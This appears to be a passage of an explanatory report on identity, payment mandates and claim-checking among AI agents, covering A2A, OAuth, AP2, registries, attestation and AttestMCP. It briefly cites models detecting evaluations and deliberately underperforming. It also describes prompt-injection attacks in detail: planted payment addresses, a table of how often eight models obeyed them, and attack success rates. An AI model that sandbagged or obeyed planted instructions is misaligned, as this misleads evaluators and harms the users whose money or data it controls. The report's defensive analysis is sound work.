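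At Eon, the right answer can depend on who is asking, because "active customer" may mean different things to different teams. A2A has no dedicated field for the user's identity. Without that information, the remote agent would have answered as if a general service account had sent the question. Eon's engineers therefore put the user's identity in `context_id`, a field meant for grouping related messages, and the remote agent reads it from there. That agent consults the data catalogue with the user's token, so its answer respects the user's role.

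The workaround depends on Eon's control of both ends. Between organizations that don't know each other, a name in a message is an unverified claim. Version 1.0 of A2A discourages clients from inventing their own `context_id` unless they know how the server will handle it, and Eon was still using version 0.3. Eon also found that A2A couldn't carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it, so it wrote an extension that adds it. Its engineers would still choose A2A, mainly because a customer's administrator can add a new agent by pasting in a web address and credentials.

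#### OAuth tokens and token exchange

Under OAuth, the traveller logs in to a service the hotel trusts and approves limited access for their agent. The agent then receives a token to present to the hotel.

If an agent uses a person's token, the service may not be able to tell the agent from the person. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list after reading a malicious web page. The logs show an employee doing a routine export, with no sign that a program did it unattended. OAuth token exchange, a standard since January 2020, lets an agent trade the token for one that names both the person who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. The new token can also have narrower permissions, so a company can use the exchange to enforce the rule that an agent may delegate only authority it holds.

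Darinor believes that most agent software still impersonates its users, and that nobody yet enforces the record of who delegated to whom. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, thinks the user's identity tends to get lost after two handovers. These are commentators' judgements rather than measurements.

Token exchange between organizations also requires deciding who issues the new token. Within one company, the company's own login server can issue it. If the traveller's agent uses a different login server from the hotel's, the hotel must either accept that server's tokens or exchange them for its own. Either way, the hotel needs a list of issuers it trusts, just as the traveller's agent needs a list of trusted card signers.

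If an agent needs a new credential during a task, A2A Protocol recommends that it receive the credential directly over a secure connection. Credentials sent inside A2A messages may pass through a chain of agents, each of which could read them. Developers who send them this way should encrypt them for the agent that requested them and make them unusable by any other agent.

### Signed payment mandates

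A payment token may show that the traveller's agent can spend €400, but not what the traveller wanted to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, records that intent in signed statements called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains the two kinds in version 0.2, from April 2026. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorized the purchase, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the user authorized the payment.

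If the traveller is present, the hotel first signs the final booking, including its price. The traveller's agent computes a hash of the signed booking, a short value that changes if any detail changes, and puts it in both mandates. A program that doesn't use a language model then shows the terms to the traveller and records their approval. Before any money moves, the hotel and the payment companies check that the mandates match the booking. Applying the approval to a different room, or raising the price from €380 to €400, would cause a mismatch.

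The traveller can also approve limits in advance and leave, by authorizing an open mandate for, for example, two nights in Lisbon at no more than €400. The mandate contains the public key of the traveller's agent, so no other agent can use it. When the agent has found a room, it signs closed mandates for that exact booking with its own key. The hotel and the provider of the payment credential check that the closed mandates stay within the limits the traveller approved. Both sides then have the same signed evidence of what the traveller allowed, along with receipts for what happened, which partly makes up for the lack of a shared log.

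The hotel still has to decide whose signature counts as the traveller's approval. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign on the traveller's behalf, and a hotel that accepts that signature relies on the company to have asked the traveller.

Mandates also protect a purchase only from the moment somebody signs them. They don't protect the catalogue entries, tool results and A2A messages that led to the purchase. If a false description leads the traveller's agent to book an unsuitable room for €390, every signature will still be valid. Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 across five ways of setting it up, and rated eight as high risk in at least one setup. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight on it. This shows that the attacks can work, but not how often real users would encounter them.

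### The Ariel University study

In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) of Ariel University looked for missing checks in three pieces of software. The first, CoralOS, is a server that coordinates agents and can hire others from a marketplace. The second, Fetch.ai's uAgents, is a framework for building agents that find each other through a central registry. The third is Google's sample code for AP2 version 0.2. Louck counts 33 flaws, one of which combines three others. Louck demonstrated about a third of them on running software, and the evidence for the rest comes mainly from the code.

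Several of the flaws involve accepting information without checking who supplied it. CoralOS took descriptions of agents from its marketplace, and uAgents took agents' addresses from its registry, without verifying a signature on either. When CoralOS hired an agent from another server, it accepted whatever payment address that server returned, with nothing to tie the address to the server's identity. In the Python sample code for AP2, the component that issues payment credentials verified the mandate but not the identity of the program presenting it.

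Louck reports that the attacks measured on running systems succeeded every time, and argues that better language models can't remove flaws of this kind. The argument is sound, because the software accepts the false information whichever model the agent uses. That success rate is less informative, however, because in the registry tests Louck replaced the real marketplace or registry with a server under the study's control. An outside attacker would first have to take over the real one or redirect its traffic. In the payment test, CoralOS accepted the wrong address, but no money changed hands.

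Louck gave eight models a marketplace description with a planted instruction to send payments to a different address, and ran 180 trials with each. The results differed between models.

| Model | Used the planted payment address |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

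Claude 3 Haiku is a small, old model, so resistance didn't depend simply on size or age. A platform that let false descriptions through would rely on each customer to choose a resistant model.

Three of the 14 AP2 flaws occurred only in the Python sample code. Eight also affected Google's version in the Go programming language or code that the two versions share. Louck attributes the remaining three to the specification itself, which, for example, doesn't enforce limits on whom an agent may pay. The coding errors matter mostly to developers who copy the sample code, because it is not a live payment service.

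Louck told all three developers about the flaws on 6 July 2026. By the end of July, Google had declined the AP2 reports under its reward programme for open-source security flaws. The other two developers had not responded, although a newer version of CoralOS had fixed one flaw. The preprint withheld the attack code until 4 October.

Louck also built a filter that checks traffic between agents and these platforms. In testing, it blocked the unsigned marketplace and registry responses and let through all 10,000 harmless requests. In practice, that protection requires registries to start signing their responses. The filter also can't protect against 14 of the flaws, because they are in parts of the software that the traffic it checks doesn't pass through.

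### Central registries and open discovery

A registry could give organizations the shared directory they lack. In Huang and colleagues' negotiation protocol, agents find each other through the Agent Name Service. This proposed directory borrows from the Domain Name System, the internet's system for looking up website names. It would use certificates to tie each agent's name to a key, so a client could check that an entry is authentic. A2A has not adopted the service, and Ghumare wrote in September 2026 that companies with many agents had to build or buy their own index.

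*A2A Trust* (2026), a draft submitted for discussion as a possible internet standard, proposes tighter central control, with a registry authority that would issue agents' certificates and check each request by an agent to create another. The draft forbids certificates that would let an agent issue further certificates. An agent with such a certificate could create others without any central check, and every signature in the chain would still be valid.

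A central registry is attractive mainly because clients need to trust only one issuer. Its operator can check applicants, watch for lookalike names, and remove a fraudulent agent for everyone at once. The registry could also vouch for a small hotel to agents that have never dealt with it.

Under open discovery, the hotel publishes a card on its own domain. It needs nobody's permission, pays no registration fee, and doesn't depend on an operator that might favour larger rivals. No single operator can see which agents everyone is looking for, and an intruder who takes over one hotel's site can falsify only that hotel's card. But every client has to judge unfamiliar publishers for itself, and the lookalike tests in A2ASecBench suggest that language models can't do this reliably by reading unsigned cards.

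Louck's results illustrate the danger of clients accepting a central registry's entries unchecked, since one compromised server could mislead them all. If only the registry signs the entries, anyone who steals its key can still forge any of them. Louck therefore mentions two further safeguards: signatures from both the publisher and the registry, or a public log of entries that outsiders can inspect.

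Double signing seems the better choice for a market of strangers. The registry could still leave the hotel out or rank it last, but it couldn't change the hotel's address without invalidating the hotel's signature. This works only if clients can get the hotel's key from somewhere other than the registry, such as the hotel's domain.

### Standards work in late 2026

Several groups are trying to standardize how agents identify themselves and prove their permissions. Confusingly, two independent proposals are both called AAuth, as Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* None of the efforts in the table had produced a finished standard by early December 2026.

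| Work | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAuth (Dick Hardt) | Authorization for agents | An input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard |
| AAuth (Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White) | An extension of OAuth for agents | A proposal to the IETF |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Identity management for agents | A draft in the IETF's working group on workload identity |
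| AUDIT | Tracing what agents did and under whose authority | An exploratory IETF meeting in November 2026 |

The IETF's OAuth group also met several times in September 2026, with more meetings planned for October, to discuss whether the standard's older assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group discusses many proposals it hasn't accepted. AUDIT is at an even earlier stage. The agenda for its November session at the IETF ruled out presentations of solutions and gave the longest slot to discussion of what a working group should cover.

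In *Back to the Future*, a post on the cybersecurity blog of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. The post sets no requirements, so a company that connects its agents to a partner's today still has to agree on the details with that partner.

Stronger identification could also expose the people behind the agents. A record of websites visited shows that somebody looked at flights, but as Flanagan points out, an agent's instructions might also reveal that the person has a medical condition and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If the traveller's agent gave the same identifier to the airline, the hotel and the bank, those companies could combine what each had learned. The hotel needs proof that the traveller authorized the booking, but that proof doesn't have to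 contain an identifier that the airline also receives.

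## Checking claims of ability and limiting the damage of false ones

The traveller's agent may know which company runs a translation agent and still not know whether that agent can translate a rental contract. It can ask for evidence that a worse agent could not produce, or it can arrange the work so that a false claim does little harm. Both approaches take money or time, and both shut out some honest agents.

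### Evidence of ability

Researchers have proposed five main kinds of evidence. Each one requires the client to trust somebody other than the agent.

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the client must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party certificate | The agent met a standard on the day of the test | The issuer | The software changes, or the client relies on the certificate for different work |
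| Hardware attestation | Which program ran and what it produced | The hardware maker or cloud provider | The right program does bad work, or an attacker extracts the signing key |
| Test task | The agent could do that task | Whoever set and marked the test | The agent does worse work after the test |
| Track record | Earlier clients reported good results | The reviewers | The owner fakes, buys or abandons the record |
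| Deposit | The company will risk that sum | Whoever settles disputes | Nobody notices the failure, or cheating pays more than the deposit |

#### Certificates

*AgentDID* (2026) describes certificates that carry test results. Its sample certificate gives an agent 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for language-model agents, with separate scores of 0.82 for planning and 0.68 for operating a computer. An issuer signs the scores, which give a client much more information than the words "legal translation" on a card. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes a similar record called AgentFacts but makes outside auditing optional, so companies can still certify themselves.

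The sample certificate ties the scores to the agent's identifier, which stays the same even if the company replaces the agent's language model. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, therefore recommend certificates that expire soon and that issuers can revoke reliably. They also warn that clients may rely on a certificate for subjects it doesn't cover. For example, a client might take a good planning score as proof that an agent knows Portuguese tenancy law.

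#### Hardware attestation

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program f loads there, the hardware computes a measurement m, a hash of the program. The program takes the client's input x and returns a reply r. The hardware then signs m together with d = Hash(x, r). The client checks the signature, compares m with the value it expects for f, and recomputes d. If everything matches, f produced the reply r to the input x.

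*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to let a company prove that it ran a particular safety filter on its agent's replies, without revealing how the agent works. The checks caught every simulated alteration of the filter, the attestation or the reply. Running in the protected area made the filters and replies 25% to 38% slower, and the machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

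The proof covers the filter but does not show that the agent is safe. One filter in the study caught only 54% of unsafe content. The filter's code has to be public, so a dishonest company can practise getting past it. The agent ran on GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the client also had to trust that service.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues tie a test result to a specific model. The auditor's test and the company's model run together in the protected area, and the hardware signs a record linking the score to hashes of both. When a client later uses the model, the protected area checks the model's hash again and stops if the company has swapped the model. This fixes the main weakness of an ordinary certificate, but an agent's ability also depends on its instructions and tools, so the record would have to cover those too.

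Running a small Llama 3.1 model in the prototype's protected area cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with their own protected areas to reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

Attestation also depends on the hardware's signing keys staying secret. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted such keys by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. Their attack, TEE.fail, affects Intel and AMD processors and undermines the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

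The attack requires physical access to the machine. Most outsiders don't have that, but a company attesting to an agent that runs on its own computer does. An attestation is therefore better evidence when an independent cloud provider runs the hardware.

#### Test tasks

A client or registry can also give an agent a sample job before any real ones. In *TessIndex* (2026), an agent that wants to join a registry performs an example task inside a protected area, and software checks the output against rules published for that kind of task. Agents that pass get the status "Verified". This suits work that software can check, but a translated contract needs a reviewer who knows both languages, and paying one may cost more than the translation.

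Short tests also give wrong results. Suppose a client requires five correct contract translations in a row, and each result is independent of the others. An agent that translates 40% of contracts correctly passes about 1% of the time, and an agent that translates 90% correctly passes 59% of the time. The test rejects nearly all the weak agents, but also 41% of the good ones.

Passing a test shows that an agent can do a task, but the agent may behave differently later. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, cite experiments in which advanced models detected that they were under evaluation or deliberately performed below their ability. A company could also send the test to a better model than the one it uses for ordinary customers. Hu and Rong suggest auditing random samples of real work and starting a new probation period after every major update. Random audits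 make it harder for an agent to detect when it is being checked.

#### Track records

The largest public experiment with agents' reputations is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers). It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected its records from three blockchains up to 13 May, when it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

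| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who appeared to be under common control | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues identified suspicious reviewers by tracing who first sent money to their accounts. A shared source is only a clue, because unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same place. The ratings lack evidence whether or not this method is reliable, since 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made the type of payment that agents there normally use.

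The standard's simple average is also easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating can move the average to any chosen value τ if that rating equals (n + 1)τ − nm. ERC-8004 sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even with ratings capped at 100, the median agent needed only one more top rating to exceed 90.

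ERC-8004's designers warn against using the unfiltered average of ratings and expect other services to judge the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. They recommend tying each rating to a real transaction, limiting each reviewer's influence, and using the median. An attacker would need about half the ratings to control the median.

Even with better arithmetic, an owner could still sell a good reputation or abandon a bad one. Each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer can take over an agent's history without having earned it. An owner with bad ratings can register again under a new name. Hu and Rong describe another tactic, "reputation milking", in which an agent behaves well on small jobs and cheats on a large one.

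An agent's record may also be accurate but cover the wrong kind of work. *AgentReputation* (2026) compares an agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate, to a newer one that has done 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate. The newer agent is the better choice for a security audit because experts reviewed its audits, while the first agent has done only ten, which were checked by automated scanners. The proposed system could reject the first agent for security audits or require a larger deposit from it.

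#### Deposits

A deposit works like the warranty in the earlier translation example, because a bad agent expects to lose it more often than a good one. Tomašev and colleagues describe a system where the agent's side puts money into escrow before the work starts. The client can challenge the result within a fixed period, but must put up a matching sum. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

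The deposit must exceed the gain from cheating, because some cheating goes unnoticed. If a company gains G from bad work and loses its deposit D with probability q, cheating is unprofitable only when qD is greater than G. Suppose a careless translation saves the company €40 and clients detect one in five such translations. The deposit must then exceed €200, which may be more than the price of the job.

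Hu and Rong point out that large deposits favour rich companies and do not deter an attacker who is willing to lose the money. There is little evidence of how deposits work between agents in practice. ERC-8004 includes a registry for independent checks, some of them backed by deposits, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed live version by mid-May 2026.

### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested AttestMCP, a defence that extends MCP with certificates. A server presents a signed certificate listing the kinds of protocol features it may use, such as tools or data resources. Software vendors would issue the certificates and recognise one another's. Every message carries a code that ties it to the server, along with a timestamp and a one-time number that prevent an attacker from sending it again. Requests from a server to the client's language model are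 labelled with their origin, and data from one server can reach another only with the user's permission.

Maloyan and Namiot call this "capability attestation", but the certificate mainly establishes who runs the server and which features it may use. A commercial server qualifies by proving control of a web domain, and an open-source server by proving control of an account in a software registry. The certificate is little evidence of ability, because nobody tests, for example, whether a translation server translates well.

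The experiment used 847 attack scenarios, 710 from two existing benchmarks and 137 new. It used four ordinary server implementations, for files, code, databases and messaging, and a hostile one built for the test. The language models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all several generations old by late 2026.

| Type of attack | Success with ordinary MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
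| Instructions planted in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks that spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts that a server sends to the client's model | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The largest reductions came in the attacks between servers and the prompts sent by servers. Maloyan and Namiot attribute these reductions to separating servers and labeling requests. They did not test the certificates alone, so the fall from 52.8% to 12.4% does not show how much certificates contribute.

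The 8.7% success rate reported for attacks between servers under AttestMCP also needs careful reading. AttestMCP's default is to ask the user before data moves between servers, but in a separate comparison, asking the user reduced the success rate only to 31.7%, with agents completing 87.4% of their tasks. Blocking all such movement reduced it to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% under ordinary MCP. The paper says that its measurements assume users review each request carefully. Real users may get less protection than the 8.7% figure suggests, or may have to give up about a third of the tasks to obtain it.

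Most of the remaining 12.4% consists of instructions planted in content that a server retrieved legitimately. If the traveller's agent opens a genuine document with a hidden instruction, every certificate and message code can still be valid. Maloyan and Namiot consider this a general weakness of language models that no protocol can remove. They did not test attackers who adapted their methods to AttestMCP.

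The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the server's certificate. A language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. These figures exclude the time a person spends answering permission requests.

#### Adoption modes and pinning

Few servers would support AttestMCP at first, so clients can run it in three modes. Clients reject servers without credentials in strict mode, ask the user to confirm each one in prompt mode, and accept them with a warning in permissive mode, which is the default during the transition.

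Permissive mode gives up most of the protection against a dishonest newcomer. A hostile server can present no credentials, pretending to be old software, and the client will still connect. A cautious client should not reward this pretence. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that if most servers remain without credentials, users will settle on permissive mode and lose the security benefits.

Pinning closes part of this gap. Once a server has presented valid credentials, the client records this and warns the user if they are later missing, as they would be if an attacker had stripped them. This is weaker than HSTS because the AttestMCP client can still connect after the warning. Pinning also gives no protection on first contact, when the client has no record of the server.

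### Limiting what a false claim can win

A client that expects some false claims to succeed can limit the damage by restricting what each agent can access. Tomašev and colleagues propose granting sensitive permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them when it ends. They also propose that the system cancel an agent's permissions along the whole chain of delegation if its reputation suddenly falls or its behaviour looks suspicious. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the program that requested them.

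Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation illustrates the benefit of such narrow permissions, but it does not measure the effort of deciding what each task needs. If the traveller's agent grants too little, the hotel's agent has to stop and ask for more. The hotel can misuse a permission that is too broad until it expires.

The resource should then check each request itself. Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment and Muruaga's tests both support this, though Muruaga's checks also made the agents less useful. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that each tool should have one narrow purpose. A tool that runs a single approved database query is safer than one that accepts any query, because the language model has fewer ways to misuse it. But the narrow tool does less, and developers have to build another for each new need.

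#### Keeping sales text away from the model

Clients can also reduce the influence of a publisher's description before they choose an agent or tool. In *Cartograph* (2026), the company that deploys a set of tools has its own language model write their descriptions and then signs them, so publishers can no longer use their own wording to attract the choosing agent's attention. Signing 22 of these descriptions took less than 50 milliseconds.

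Wang found that small models chose better without sales text, which suggests that rewriting descriptions could help. But rewriting doesn't check whether the description is true. If the company's model has only the publisher's documentation to work from, it may repeat a false claim in plainer language.

#### Comparing behaviour with the card

A monitor could compare an agent's actions with the claims on its card. No part of the A2ASecBench test system did this. The closest recent design is AEGIS, which *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes for agents on shared scientific computers. AEGIS derives limits from the job an agent has permission to run, then attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. It also looks for patterns across several agents, which could reveal cooperation that seems harmless when each agent is viewed alone.

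AEGIS compares an agent's actions with the job it was authorized to do rather than with its agent card. This is probably the better standard, because an agent could declare a long list of skills and stay within it while doing something the client never requested. An agent asked to book a hotel, for example, should be judged by whether its actions served that booking.

Monitoring is harder between companies. The operator of a scientific computer can observe what programs do on it, while the traveller's agent receives only the hotel agent's messages and results. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent in a chain monitor the next one and pass back a signed report. The traveller would then have to trust the hotel to do its own job and to judge its payment agent honestly.

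#### Human approval

A person can stop a costly action that the software would allow, such as a non-refundable booking. This works only if the person reads the request and has enough information to judge it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking, and users may not understand the security consequences. AttestMCP's results depend on careful review, but Maloyan and Namiot did not study real users.

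Tomašev and colleagues would therefore let routine work proceed and ask for a justification or a human decision only when a task is critical or uncertain. For the traveller, one request showing the final price and cancellation terms would probably be more useful than ten requests about individual messages. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends that companies prevent ordinary users from switching off confirmation prompts where the risk is unacceptable.

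#### Refusing to fall back

A client that refuses to continue without a protection removes the reward for pretending to lack it, but also turns away honest agents with old software. It could currently lose a lot of business this way, since Lane found that most published agent cards do not even follow the A2A standard. No published test measures this loss.

The refusal can be partial. If the hotel's agent says it does not support an extension that enforces spending limits, the traveller's agent can still ask about prices and available rooms, then pay through a bank that applies the €400 cap itself. Because the cap still applies, the hotel gains nothing by hiding its support for the extension, and it keeps the booking if its agent told the truth.

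### When light checks are enough

Checking every claim would make many small exchanges pointless. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which negotiating and verifying a task takes more resources than the task is worth. Hu and Rong propose four levels of checking, with stricter checks for agents that could do more harm.

| Level | Kind of work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Public questions and drafts | The agent's own claims, any available certificates, read-only access |
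| T1 | Small or reversible payments and changes | Signed requests, narrow permissions, receipts, small refundable deposits |
| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Attestation or other proof, short-lived permissions, deposits or insurance that match the worst likely loss |
| T3 | Safety-critical work | All of these, plus human control, independent backup agents and limits that nobody can override |

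Hu and Rong proposed these levels without testing them, but the reasoning behind the lowest one is sound. If the traveller's agent asks ten hotels for their prices, one false answer wastes a few seconds, and the agent can compare it with the others. Requiring hardware attestation from each hotel would be a greater burden than the mistake and would exclude most small hotels. A new agent also needs some low-risk work to build an honest record.

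The client has to judge the stakes by what it could lose, which may be more than the price of the job. Even if the translation is free, the rental contract contains the traveller's name, address and income. Small losses can also add up when an agent makes thousands of purchases. Hu and Rong would have the platform intercept any action that exceeds an agent's current level and apply the stricter checks first, so that an agent admitted to answer a question about prices cannot take a payment without passing them.
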